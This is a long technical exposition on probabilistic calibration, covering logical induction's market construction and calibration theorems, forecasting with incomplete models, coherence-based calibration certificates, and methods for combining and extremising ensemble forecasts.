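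new price = max(0, min(1, old price + firm's order at the old prices))

The map raises the price of anything the firm wants to buy and lowers the price of anything it wants to sell, while keeping every price between $0 and $1. It does this by adding a number of contracts to a price, which makes no economic sense, but only the prices that the map leaves unchanged matter. With three statements, the possible price lists form a cube, and with more statements, a higher-dimensional cube. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem says that any continuous map from such a cube to itself leaves at least one point unchanged. *Market Logic I*, which sketches a similar market without building in a particular logic, also relies on bounded prices to guarantee a fixed point.

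At a fixed point, for each statement, the firm makes no trade, buys at $1 or sells at $0, so it can't gain in any world. This extends the argument behind defensive forecasting from one event to many statements at once. The market maker must set the prices together because a trader's order for one statement can depend on the price of another.

The exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so MarketMaker tries lists of rational prices one by one until it finds one at which the firm gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in any world. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the search ends, but it can take an extremely long time. For 20 statements priced to the nearest cent, there are about 10⁴⁰ possible lists, and each must be checked in up to about a million worlds.

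MarketMaker needs no mathematical knowledge, because its guarantee covers even worlds that contradict known theorems. Apart from what the traders work out for themselves, theorems affect prices only through the Budgeter, which uses them to rule out worlds and so changes how much each trader can bet.

### Two traders and one statement

Suppose the firm has only two traders. The first has weight 1/4 and orders 0.8 − m contracts at a price of m dollars. The second has weight 1/8 and orders 0.5 − m contracts at that price. A negative order is a sale.

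At 50 cents, the firm's order is ¼ × 0.3 + ⅛ × 0, or 0.075 contracts, so the map raises the price to 57.5 cents. Applying it again gives 62.2 cents, and further steps approach 70 cents. There the first trader's weighted purchase of 0.025 contracts exactly matches the second's weighted sale, and the price stays put. (The map doesn't always settle down like this when repeated, which is why MarketMaker searches instead.)

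The result resembles a Kelly market's weighted average, with 80% counting twice as much as 50%, but a trader's influence here also depends on how sharply its orders respond to the price. If the second trader ordered 2 × (0.5 − m) contracts, the price would be 65 cents.

Now suppose each trader has a budget of $1 and places the same kind of order on a new statement every day. The deductive process proves each statement the following night. The second trader sells 0.2 contracts at 70 cents each and then has to pay $1 per contract, so it loses 6 cents a day before weighting.

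| Day | Price | Second trader's loss | Its money afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0¢ | 6¢ | 94¢ |
| 16 | 70.0¢ | 6¢ | 4¢ |
| 17 | 72.7¢ | 4¢ | 0¢ |
| 18 | 80.0¢ | 0¢ | 0¢ |

On day 17, the Budgeter cuts the second trader's order to what that trader can afford, so the price rises a little. From day 18, only the first trader is left, and the price is the one at which it neither buys nor sells.

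In the full algorithm, copies of the second trader with larger budgets would still be active. If these are the first two traders on the list, their copies have total weights of 1/2 and 1/4, which again gives a price of 70 cents. The price would rise to 74 cents when the second trader's $1 copy stopped, then to about 77 cents when its $2 copy stopped, and so on towards 80 cents.

If no proofs arrived, the first trader would run out of money instead. It risks 7 cents a day, and every unsettled contract might turn out to be worthless, so its $1 would last about two weeks. The price would then drop to 50 cents. A sensible trader therefore waits for old bets to settle before placing new ones. Garrabrant and colleagues often limit the traders they construct for their proofs to one unsettled contract at a time.

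### Why no trader can exploit these prices

The proof takes three steps:

1. Suppose trader k exploits the market. Its losses have some limit, so a copy with a larger budget b never has an order scaled down, and that copy exploits the market too. (Entering on day k instead of day 1 changes its gains by only a fixed amount.)
2. The firm receives 2^(−k−b) of that copy's gains, and all the other copies together can lose at most $2. The firm's gains therefore have a lower limit but no upper limit.
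3. MarketMaker allows the firm to gain at most ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, which never exceeds $1. This contradicts the second step, so trader k can't exist.

The same steps limit what any one trader can win. A copy of trader k with budget b can never be more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars ahead. For the 20th trader on the list with a budget of $1, that is about $6.3 million. The limit is finite, which is all the criterion requires, but it allows many bad prices before the market has to improve. A Kelly trader that starts with the same weight, about one two-millionth of the money, has a similar limit: it can multiply its wealth by at most about two million.

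### A sentence about its own price

The sentences in the market can refer to the program that sets the prices. One of them amounts to "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". If its price that day is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and its contract is worth $1; otherwise the sentence is false and the contract is worthless.

Suppose traders could submit rules with jumps, such as buying a contract if the price is below 50 cents and selling one otherwise. The adjustment map would then send every price below 50 cents to $1 and every other price to zero, so it would have no fixed point. Whatever price MarketMaker chose, a trader using this rule would gain at least 50 cents a day, and with a new sentence of this kind every day it would exploit the market.

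The continuity requirement means the trader has to change its order gradually as the price changes. It might buy one contract at 49 cents or less, sell one at 51 cents or more, and trade proportionally smaller amounts in between. At exactly 50 cents it doesn't trade, so it has no bet on the sentence, even though the sentence is false at that price.

MarketMaker may also set a price slightly below 50 cents if the trader gains little from it. At 49.99 cents, the trader buys a hundredth of a contract and gains half a cent. The algorithm would allow that gain on day 7 but not on day 8. If the firm consisted of this trader alone, the price on day 20 could be at most about two millionths of a cent below 50 cents.

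Garrabrant and colleagues prove that in every logical inductor, the price of a sentence like "my price is below 80 cents" approaches the threshold it mentions, in this case 80 cents. They compare this to a friend with a brain scanner who asks how likely it is that, at 10 o'clock tomorrow, you will assign this very claim a probability under 80%. If you grow confident in the claim, your probability rises above 80% and makes it false, and if you grow doubtful, your probability falls below 80% and makes it true. The only stable probability is so close to 80% that you can't tell which side of it your scan will fall on. Dawid's contrary weather, where it rained whenever the forecast was below 50%, had the same effect on a defensive forecaster.

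The continuity requirement in effect means that each trader can read the prices only to some finite precision, although that precision can improve from day to day. The market loses little from this, because a trader that wants a sharp threshold can use a very steep slope instead.

### Traders that know only one thing

A Kelly bettor that is right about only one thing loses money on everything else. A trader in a logical inductor can use the prices that all the traders have produced together and bet against a single kind of mistake in them. It can do this without estimating the probability of most statements, or even of the ones it trades.

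For example, a statement and its double negation ("it is not the case that it is not raining") should cost the same. One trader could buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other, without interpreting the statement. Another could watch for a price that keeps swinging between 40 and 60 cents, buying one contract at the bottom and selling it at the top for a profit of 20 cents a cycle. If the swings never stopped, this trader would exploit the market, so every price in a logical inductor eventually settles down. The trader must limit its position, though. If it bought ten times as many contracts each cycle, its possible losses would have no limit, and the Budgeter would eventually stop each of its copies.

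A program might take longer and longer to run on larger inputs but always output 0, 1 or 2. A third trader could buy "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" whenever the price is below 95 cents, then wait for the theorem prover to confirm it. Unless the price eventually stays above 95 cents, the trader's profits grow without limit. The market therefore learns to price the statement about input n correctly on day n, even if the proof won't arrive for centuries.

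TradingFirm also includes the correctors that can calibrate a Kelly market, since it lists every efficient trader.

Like Hanson's market maker, MarketMaker takes the other side of every trade, but it reads the orders first and then sets prices at which it can lose almost nothing. Its total loss to the firm therefore never exceeds $1, however many statements and days there are.

### What the prices leave out

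Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh object that the algorithm ignores how general statements relate to their instances. Suppose a program never halts, but the axioms can't prove it. The price of "it runs for more than n steps" approaches $1 as the days go by, but the price of "it never halts" stays below $1 however many steps people check.

A better algorithm couldn't fix this completely. Mercier and colleagues prove that if a coherent forecaster's belief in every general statement matched its belief in longer and longer lists of instances, it would give probability 1 to every true statement of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. No program can do that, even if it revises its answers forever.

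Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also object that the market's axioms are assumed from the start, when ideally an axiom would be trusted because betting on it had made money. They propose a different contract, which treats a statement as a game. Someone who holds a contract on "some number has this property" may exchange it for a contract on any finite list of candidates. The price then measures how much traders would pay to play the game, which isn't always the probability that the statement is true.

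Logical induction also cannot focus on the questions that matter for a decision. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) develops a criterion for agents that make choices under the same limits on computing. Such an agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose predictions of high rewards come true. The repeated tests should help with a weakness of decision markets, in which an option's price can stay wrong forever because nobody tries that option.

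The hardest limit for a user is that no program can compute how long to wait for a provable statement's price to get close to $1. Suppose one could compute, for any provable statement, a day after which its price would stay above 99 cents, and a similar deadline for every other level below $1. One could then decide whether any statement is provable by searching for a proof while checking whether the price was below any level after that level's deadline. The search would eventually find a proof if the statement were provable, and otherwise the check would eventually find a missed deadline, because the price of an unprovable statement stays below some level short of $1. No program can decide in general what is provable, so no program can compute the deadlines.

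## What calibration does a logical inductor guarantee?

A logical inductor's prices are calibrated in the long run, with some important exceptions. Garrabrant and colleagues proved four theorems comparing these prices with the truth. Each proof constructs traders that could exploit the market if the theorem were false.

All four concern a list of statements that an efficient program can write out, though the program doesn't have to determine which statements are true. Each statement must be decidable, meaning the axioms either prove or refute it. Let mᵢ be the price of statement i on day i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the statement is provable and 0 if it is refutable.

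### Recurring calibration

Suppose a user wants to check the prices near 70 cents. Give each day a weight vᵢ that is zero unless the price is between 69 and 71 cents, and that rises quickly but continuously to 1 inside that range. The weighted frequency of true statements is:

(v₁y₁ + … + vₙyₙ) / (v₁ + … + vₙ)

The recurring calibration theorem applies if the total weight grows without limit, which requires the price to keep returning to this range. If the frequency converges, its limit is between 69% and 71%. If it doesn't converge, it still comes arbitrarily close to some value in that range infinitely often. The same holds for any range with rational endpoints.

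If the frequency settled at 60%, a trader could sell a contract whenever the price was in the range. It would take in about 70 cents each time and pay out 60 cents on average. Like other traders in this market, it would have to limit its unsettled contracts.

A forecaster can cheat on this and other calibration tests by making deliberately wrong forecasts to offset its earlier errors. The next theorem rules this out.

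### Recurring unbiasedness

Now let the weights wᵢ be any numbers between 0 and 1 that an efficient program can compute from the day and the price history, as long as they vary continuously with the prices. They might select every second statement, or statements that cost more than 50 cents. The market's bias on the selected statements is:

[w₁(m₁ − y₁) + … + wₙ(mₙ − yₙ)] / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

If the total weight grows without limit, the bias comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again, and if the bias converges, it converges to zero. Recurring calibration is the special case in which the weights select sentences whose prices fall in a given range. The general theorem resembles multicalibration with a group for every pattern that an efficient program can find.

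To see why, suppose the selected contracts are too cheap by an average of more than 2 cents from some day on. The proof uses a separate trader for each possible starting day. The trader that starts on day 99 buys at most a ten-thousandth of a contract at a time until it has bought one whole contract, so its purchases cover at least 10,000 statements. The purchases are this small because the trader missed the earlier statements, which might have been the most underpriced. Missing them costs it at most about 1 cent, so it still gains at least 1 cent when its contracts settle. Traders that start later buy in even smaller amounts. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor can't offer such profits forever.

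The argument fails if the bias keeps changing sign, because a trader might finish buying when the contracts have been too expensive. So the theorem guarantees only that the bias keeps returning to zero.

### A correct price with a terrible record

Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which the bias could swing forever. The statements come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the statements in a cluster are true if a particular digit of π is even, and false if it is odd. The digits are so far out that nobody can compute them in time, so the right price for every statement in the later clusters is 50 cents. The table shows what might happen to a forecaster that always gives 50%.

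| Cluster | Number of statements | Truth value | Share of all statements so far that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | true | 100% |
| 2 | 10 | false | 9% |
| 3 | 100 | true | 91% |
| 4 | 1,000 | true | 99% |
| 5 | 10,000 | false | 10% |
| 6 | 100,000 | false | 1% |
| 7 | 1,000,000 | true | 90% |

Each cluster is about nine times as large as all the earlier ones combined, so the latest digit largely determines the record. The share of true statements passes 50% about a ninth of the way through the seventh cluster, and the forecaster looks calibrated only around that point. At the end of the cluster, the forecaster's reliability penalty is 0.16, which would normally suggest very poor forecasts.

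Counting each cluster once is fairer and gives four true clusters out of seven. Studies of real prediction markets group contracts by event for the same reason. Garrabrant and colleagues also considered checking conditional probabilities, such as the probability of a statement given that the one before it is true. They rejected this because the first n − 1 statements have 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible combinations of truth values, and small errors in that many conditional probabilities could add up to a useless price for statement n.

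### Unbiasedness from feedback

The record swings because the market has to price a whole cluster before it learns whether any statement in it is true. The third theorem avoids this by testing only statements that are far enough apart. If the tested days are f(1), f(2) and so on, a program must be able to decide whether the statement from day f(i) is true, using a number of steps at most proportional to f(i + 1). All other days have zero weight. If the total weight still grows without limit, the bias defined above converges to zero.

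The trader in this proof bets like the sceptic in defensive forecasting, but with longer gaps between bets. It invests a small, fixed fraction of its wealth on each test day and sells its contracts on the next one. It doesn't have to wait for the theorem prover to settle them, because a logical inductor eventually prices a statement correctly once its truth is easy to compute. Suppose the tested contracts cost 50 cents each and 60% of them are on true statements. If the trader buys three contracts for every $100 it has, its wealth typically grows about 18-fold over 1,000 tests.

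The theorem suits daily weather forecasts, where each outcome is known before the next forecast. It is much less useful for the clusters, because computing one of the later digits takes far longer than writing out the next several clusters, so the tests would have to skip nearly all the clusters.

### Learning pseudorandom frequencies

The first three theorems concern averages, while the fourth is about individual prices. A list of statements is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every weighting allowed in the unbiasedness theorem whose total grows without limit:

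(w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) → p

In other words, no efficient method can select statements that are true more or less often than the rest. The theorem then guarantees that the price of statement n on day n also converges to p.

For example, statement n might be that a certain extremely remote digit of π is a 7. If nobody can efficiently predict these digits, the price approaches 10 cents. The assumption that nobody can is plausible, but *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* reports no known proof either way.

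If the price kept falling to 5 cents, a trader could buy a contract each time it did, provided its previous contract had settled. It would run a quick check each day to see whether it had. After 1,000 purchases, the trader would have spent $50 and received about $100.

The clusters aren't pseudorandom in this sense because their frequency of true statements never settles. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a more general version that uses only "patient" weightings, which put a limited total weight on the statements between day n and some later day f(n). With a suitable choice of f, even a cluster of a billion statements gets no more than a fixed total weight. If the digits are unpredictable, the frequency under these weightings is 50%, so the logical inductor's price converges to the correct price of 50 cents, although its ordinary calibration record may oscillate forever.

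### A guarantee with no date

None of these theorems limits how long the prices can take to become reliable. If someone set every price to zero for the first trillion days of a logical inductor, it would still be one, because traders can make only a finite profit in that time and the criterion rules out only unlimited profits.

The rate of improvement is also unknown. No program can compute how long to wait for the price of a provable statement to approach $1, and the calibration theorems don't specify a rate either. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal" but don't calculate it, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and candidate prices.

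Critics can therefore object that we learn nothing from the guarantee about any system people will use. No finite record of prices could show that a system isn't a logical inductor, so describing a system as one gives no reason to trust its price today.

Garrabrant and colleagues accept that their algorithm is impractical, but they compare it to Solomonoff induction, whose basic method of combining many experts and rewarding the accurate ones is common in machine learning. They hope reliable systems will be easier to build if engineers can relate practical shortcuts to an ideal method that is known to work. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* argues instead that no theory could tell people what odds to offer on every mathematical conjecture, so the most we can ask is that a system learn good odds from repeated problems.

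This second reply is right about mathematics in general, but finite guarantees are possible for narrower problems. With 100 sceptics and daily outcomes, defensive forecasting kept the error in forecasts near 30% to at most 4.3 percentage points after 10,000 days of full weight. The logical induction algorithm's limits on what traders can win are much looser. If the 20th trader on its list gained 10 cents a day from mispriced statements, it could take 63 million days to reach its limit of about $6.3 million. At the same rate, the 100th trader could take nearly 10³² days to reach its limit.

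The difference comes from how many patterns each market is meant to learn. A logical inductor has to consider every efficient trader, while a designer can choose a few hundred that seem useful. The proofs suggest some traders to include, such as those that check a price range, and show how to stop them from holding too many unsettled contracts.

### Models that describe only part of the world

A Bayesian forecaster needs one of its hypotheses to be completely correct, which is often unrealistic because the world is more complicated than the forecaster. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) extends the market method to hypotheses that describe only some features of the world.

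An incomplete model is a set of probability distributions that contains every mixture of its members. For example, one model might contain every distribution in which the chance of rain is at least 60% whenever air pressure is falling. It makes no prediction about other days. Another of Kosoy's examples is a sensor with three possible readings that gives a random reading 30% of the time. Each reading then has a chance of at least 10%, whatever the sensor is measuring.

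Kosoy proves that for any countable list of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose forecasts converge to every true model on the list. More precisely, the distance between the forecast and the nearest distribution in the model goes to zero with probability 1. This holds even if several models are true at once and an adversary chooses everything they leave open in response to the forecasts.

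The proof uses a market in which each model has gamblers that profit if the model is true and the forecast violates it. Suppose the forecast gives one of the sensor's readings a 4% chance. A gambler can buy a contract on that reading for 4 cents, and if the model is true, the contract is worth at least 10 cents on average. Once the forecast gives all three readings at least 10%, the gambler has no reason to bet. As in logical induction, a fixed-point theorem shows that there is always a forecast that prevents the gamblers from profiting as a group. Forecasts chosen this way therefore can't keep violating a true model by any fixed amount.

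Such a gambler doesn't have to predict anything outside its model, much like the logical inductor's trader that compares a statement with its double negation. Kosoy's setting differs because the observations are random and the forecast covers the whole infinite future. The forecast can therefore include events several steps ahead, although the user must choose in advance how much weight later events get. The theorem doesn't account for the computation required and gives no rate of convergence, so it is no more practical than logical induction.

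### Hypotheses that must keep their promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* applies similar ideas to an agent that makes choices. In each round, the agent picks one of several options, estimates its reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. These promises act like bids for control of the decision.

The theory has two requirements. The agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. And if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have evidence against it. To collect this evidence, the agent follows the hypothesis's recommendation in some rounds and keeps a record:

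record = sum of (reward − promise) over the test rounds

The agent can keep rejecting the hypothesis only if this record falls without limit.

Suppose that in each round the agent can either take a known payment x or bet that a remote binary digit of π is 1. The bet pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing otherwise. Nobody can predict the digits, so the bet pays 0.5 on average. The table shows three hypotheses after 100 typical tests each.

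| Hypothesis | Promise | Average reward in tests | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the payment | x | x | 0 |
| Always bet on the digit, with a modest promise | 0.49 | 0.50 | +1 |
| Always bet on the digit, with an inflated promise | 0.90 | 0.50 | −40 |

The agent may keep rejecting the inflated promise, but not the other two. Its estimate must therefore eventually be at least x and at least 0.49 in every round, and hypotheses with promises even closer to 0.5 raise the 0.49 towards 0.5. Because the estimates can't exceed the rewards on average, the agent must earn this much. To do so, it must nearly always take the payment when x is above 0.5 and bet on the digit when x is below 0.5.

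The requirement on estimates is weaker than calibration. An agent that always bets on the digit could alternate between estimates of 0 and 1 and still meet the requirement, because its estimates average 0.5. The remaining constraints on the estimates come from the hypotheses.

The theory can also handle options whose value depends on the agent's own choice. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.5, and the other would give a reward of 1 only if the agent didn't choose it. An agent that knew the value of both options would face a contradiction, because it would want whichever option it was not going to choose. A hypothesis that recommends the safe option and predicts a reward of 0.5 is always correct, so the agent learns to take the safe option nearly every time. Like the calibration theorems, these results hold only in the limit, and the agent may choose badly for a long time first.

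### Statements that never settle

All these results depend on outcomes or rewards that eventually arrive. The four calibration theorems exclude statements that the axioms can neither prove nor refute, because such statements have no outcome to compare with the price.

Logical induction still restricts the prices of such statements, because it values a trader's contracts in every plausible world. In the limit, the prices form a coherent probability distribution over all the worlds that are consistent with the axioms. Suppose the axioms prove that exactly one of three statements is true but can't settle which. Their limiting prices must sum to $1. How far an undecidable statement's price must stay from zero and $1 depends on how complicated the statement is. If the shortest program that writes out the statement has κ bits, its limiting price is at least:

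C × 2^(−κ)

Here C is a positive constant, the same for all statements. The price must also stay at least this far below $1. Within these limits, the three prices could be 20, 30 and 50 cents or 80, 15 and 5 cents, and no proof will ever show which set is better.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh look for contracts that would give more of these statements an outcome. Some cases are easy. A contract on "Bob will die" can pay $1 when Bob dies. A contract on "Bob is immortal" can pay $1 immediately and require the holder to return it if Bob dies.

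Statements that combine "some" and "every" are harder. For example, it is false that some whole number is at least as large as every other. A contract might check this claim among the numbers up to 100, then up to 1,000, and so on, but every check would succeed because any finite list of numbers has a largest one. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that, for sufficiently complex statements, no computable payment rule can converge to $1 for every true statement and to $0 for every false one.

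Their alternative treats a statement as a game. The holder of a contract on the largest number must first name a finite list of candidates, such as the numbers from 1 to 1,000. The opponent then names 1,001, and the holder loses. Nobody can win with this contract, so it should be worthless.

Because each game ends with a claim that a computer can check, a user could record how often contracts priced at 70 cents pay out. But this would test only whether the price matches the holder's chance of winning the game. A contract on the statement that a number with some property exists may be cheap even if the statement is true, because no trader can find the number.

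### Does coherence show calibration?

If outcomes are missing, a user can still check whether the prices of related statements are coherent. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) shows that such a check can sometimes prove that a forecaster is miscalibrated, but can never prove that one is calibrated. The limiting prices of a logical inductor would pass every coherence check, but so would the Sahara prices of 90 cents for rain every day.

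Incoherence is also an unreliable measure of miscalibration. Suppose four kinds of day are equally common, and a user asks a model separately for the chance of rain and the chance of dry weather.

| Kind of day | Answer for rain | Answer for dry weather | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% | 150% |
| 3 | 0% | 75% | 75% |
| 4 | 100% | 25% | 125% |

If only the first two kinds of day existed, the answers could be perfectly calibrated and still be incoherent every day. If it never rained on days of the first kind and always rained on days of the second, the rain answers would be correct, and half of the days with a 50% answer for dry weather would be dry.

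The other two kinds of day make some miscalibration unavoidable. If the rain answers are right, days of the third kind are always dry and days of the fourth kind are never dry, so the dry-weather answers on those days are wrong by 25 percentage points. Averaged over all the days and both questions, the error is 6.25 points, and Kato shows that no other pattern of weather would make it smaller. The average distance from coherence is 18.75 points, so an auditor who reported that as the calibration error would claim three times as much error as can be proved from the answers.

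Kato's general method uses a bettor who sees the model's answers but never learns the weather. For each bet, the bettor assumes whichever outcome would be worst for them. If they still profit on average, the answers can't be calibrated, and the average profit, which Kato calls a certificate, is a lower bound on the calibration error. A certificate of zero means only that the method doesn't prove miscalibration.

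The kind of calibration the certificate tests depends on what information the bettor may use. To test each answer separately, the bettor's stake on a question must depend only on the answer to that question. Even then, a tiny change in the answers can make the best possible bound jump from zero to more than 25 percentage points. Kato prevents such jumps by requiring the stakes to change gradually with the answers, much as the sceptics' orders do in defensive forecasting.

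These checks are useful for AI models that answer each question separately. Kato cites an audit of Jev, a commercial model whose documentation calls it calibrated. When the auditors asked it separately about three mutually exclusive labels, its probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. In Kato's own study of four models on two data sets, seven of the eight combinations qualified for the final test, and all seven certificates were positive, ranging from 0.029 to 0.194. Each certificate covers a weighted average of the errors on a group of related questions, so it can't identify which answers are wrong.

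## Are ensembles of models calibrated like markets?

An ensemble combines the forecasts of several models into one, usually by averaging them. The price in a Kelly market is also an average, weighted by wealth. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that if calibrated forecasters sometimes disagree, any weighted average that uses more than one of them is miscalibrated.

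### Why averaging loses calibration

Suppose it rains on half of all days, and two forecasters each get a signal that is right 80% of the time. The signals' errors are independent. Each forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain if their signal points to rain and 20% if not, so both are calibrated.

| Forecasts | Share of days | Average forecast | Frequency of rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 80% | 34% | 80% | 94% |
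| One 80%, one 20% | 32% | 50% | 50% |
| Both 20% | 34% | 20% | 6% |

Both signals point to rain on 64% of wet days (0.8 × 0.8) and 4% of dry days (0.2 × 0.2). So when both forecasters say 80%, the chance of rain is 0.64/0.68, or 94%. The average of their forecasts is still 80%, because an average always lies within the range of its inputs.

The average is still better than either forecaster. Its Brier score is 0.131, compared with 0.16 for each of them, and correcting its calibration would lower the score to 0.118.

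A short calculation covers the general case. Let the forecasts be p₁ and p₂, let y be 1 if it rains and 0 if not, and let m be the average that gives p₁ a weight of w. If a forecast p is calibrated, p(y − p) averages zero, because the errors cancel at each value of p. Applying this to p₁ and p₂ gives:

average of m(y − m) = w(1 − w) × average of (p₁ − p₂)²

The right-hand side is positive if the forecasters ever disagree, so m can't be calibrated. Its errors average zero overall, so they must tend to be positive when m is high and negative when it is low, which means the average is too close to the middle. The favourite-longshot bias has the same shape, so traders who each know something different could produce it even if all of them are calibrated, as long as they don't learn from the price.

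In a Kelly market, the weights don't stay equal. Whenever the two forecasters disagree, the one that is right quadruples its wealth relative to the other. Each is right in half of these disagreements, but after 100 days one of them has typically, by luck, ended up with over 99% of the money. The price then nearly matches the richer forecaster's predictions. It is calibrated again, but it has lost the other forecaster's information, and its Brier score has risen to about 0.16. A corrector that uses only the price can't improve it, because it rains on 80% of the days when the price is 80 cents. A trader that uses both forecasts could predict rain with 94% probability when they agree on rain, and its wealth would grow about 13% a day faster than the richer forecaster's.

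Averaging can also improve calibration. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, proved that averaging tends to make forecasts less confident, which helps explain why it works well when the individual forecasters are overconfident. Suppose the two forecasters each say 94% or 6% instead of 80% or 20%. Each is then off by 14 percentage points, but their average is perfectly calibrated. It is 94% when both predict rain and 50% when they disagree, which matches how often it rains in each case.

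### When forecasters share information

If both forecasters saw the same signal, the combined forecast should stay at 80% rather than rise to 94%. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) gives an example with a basket that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters each see one flip of it land heads. Each concludes that the chance it is the two-headed coin is 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the combined answer is also 2/3, but if they saw different flips, it is 4/5. The forecasts are the same either way, so no formula that uses only the forecasts can give the right answer in both cases.

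Even knowing that the forecasters' information is independent isn't enough. Another example, adapted from theirs, has four equally common kinds of day (A, B, C and D). Alice knows only whether a day is one of A and B or one of C and D. Bob knows only whether it is one of A and C or one of B and D. The table shows three possible climates.

| | Rain on A | Rain on B | Rain on C | Rain on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
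| Climate 1 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Climate 2 | 90% | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| Climate 3 | 50% | 70% | 70% | 10% |

Alice and Bob both say 60% on days of kind A in all three climates. The right answer could be 70%, 90% or 50%, so pushing the average away from 50% could make it worse.

Satopää and colleagues then assume that forecasters see overlapping parts of a large pool of small pieces of evidence. Under this model, pushing the average slightly towards 0% or 100% is more likely to help than to hurt. The best push is larger when there are more forecasters, or when they are better informed or more diverse. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) likewise concludes that a close team's average needs little adjustment, while an average of widely different sources needs a lot.

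### Repairing the average

Extremising means pushing an average forecast towards 0% or 100%. One way is to raise the odds to a power. A forecast of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and squaring them gives 16 to 1, or 94%. Ranjan and Gneiting instead pass the average through an S-shaped curve from the beta distribution. With both parameters set to 3, the curve turns 80% into 94% and leaves 50% unchanged. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, explains that a designer can use past outcomes to fit the curve and the forecasters' weights together. The right correction may change over time, and *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) develops corrections that can change too.

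A logarithmic pool averages the forecasters' log odds instead of their probabilities, which gives confident forecasts more influence. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) compares the two kinds of average when one expert gives an outcome 99.9% and another gives it 50%. If both are calibrated, the first has strong evidence and the second has none. The table compares this case with the two forecasters who both say 80%, assuming a base rate of 50%.

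| | Both say 80% | One says 99.9%, one says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 80% | 75% |
| Logarithmic pool | 80% | 97% |
| Linear pool with squared odds | 94% | 90% |
| Sum of log odds | 94% | 99.9% |
| Right answer, independent signals | 94% | 99.9% |

The logarithmic pool helps when one forecaster knows more than the other, but it doesn't become more confident when two forecasters with separate evidence agree. Adding the log odds handles both cases but fails badly if the forecasters share evidence. Ten copies of a model that each assign a probability of 80% would produce odds of about a million to one.

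A logarithmic pool is also sensitive to a single extreme forecast. If one expert gives an event a chance of one in a million and another gives it 50%, a pool with equal weights gives it 0.1%. If the event happens, the log loss is 6.9, compared with 1.4 for a linear pool. Neyman and Roughgarden show that no method of learning the weights can guarantee low regret if experts may be arbitrarily wrong. They also give an algorithm whose regret against the best fixed weights grows only slightly faster than √T if the experts are calibrated, or if no expert ever understates an outcome's probability by more than a fixed factor.

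In stacking, the designer trains a second model to predict outcomes from the forecasts, and so doesn't have to guess how much evidence the forecasters share. With enough data from the two independent forecasters, the second model would learn to add their log odds. If they always saw the same signal, it would learn to count that signal once. Stacking requires a long record of similar questions, and the weights can become inaccurate if the forecasters change.

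Recalibration needs less data because it uses only the pooled forecast and the outcomes. But it can't recover information lost in averaging. For example, it has to adjust an average of 75% the same way whether two forecasters both said 75% or one said 99.9% and the other said 50%.

The gains can be modest. Satopää and colleagues tested several methods of combining forecasts of 123 world events by 44 "super-forecasters", the top performers in an earlier year of a forecasting tournament. The plain average had a Brier score of 0.132, the logarithmic pool 0.128, and a method based on their model 0.123. The reliability penalty fell from 0.026 to 0.020.

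### Programs that paid one another

Researchers built programs as markets long before they asked whether the prices were calibrated. In the 1980s, the computer scientist John Holland described the bucket brigade, a method for training if-then rules. Each rule has a store of wealth and bids part of it for the right to act. A rule that wins pays its bid to the rules that acted just before it, and any reward from outside goes to the rules acting when it arrives. Over many runs, wealth flows back to the rules that set up a success many steps earlier.

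Eric Baum's Hayek machine, from the late 1990s, used stricter accounting. Its programs bid for ownership of the whole task. The winner pays the previous owner, acts, keeps any reward and then sells the task to the next bidder. Baum insisted that these payments neither create nor destroy money. If one program paid 10 coins and two earlier programs each received 10, a group of useless programs could grow rich by paying one another. When every coin received comes from another program, the programs can profit as a group only by earning more reward from outside.

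Baum and Igor Durdanovic reported in 2000 that such an economy learned to solve almost all random block-stacking puzzles with stacks 200 blocks high, while competing methods could handle stacks of at most eight. The bids estimated future reward, not the probability of an event, so calibration in the usual sense doesn't apply. But the accounting rule matters just as much in a forecasting market, where nightly gifts of money can keep a bad trader influential forever.

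In 2011, Amos Storkey's *Machine Learning Markets* connected prices directly to methods of combining models. Kelly bettors produce a linear pool. Traders with exponential utility produce a logarithmic pool. If such a trader believes p, faces a price of m and has risk aversion a, the number of contracts it buys is:

q = (log odds of p − log odds of m) / a

Purchases must equal sales, so the log odds of the price are an average of the traders' log odds, weighted by 1/a, where a is a trader's risk aversion. Wealth doesn't appear in the formula, so accurate traders gain influence only if the designer makes them less cautious as they grow richer. No utility function can turn two forecasts of 80% into a price of 94 cents, because both traders would want to sell at that price.

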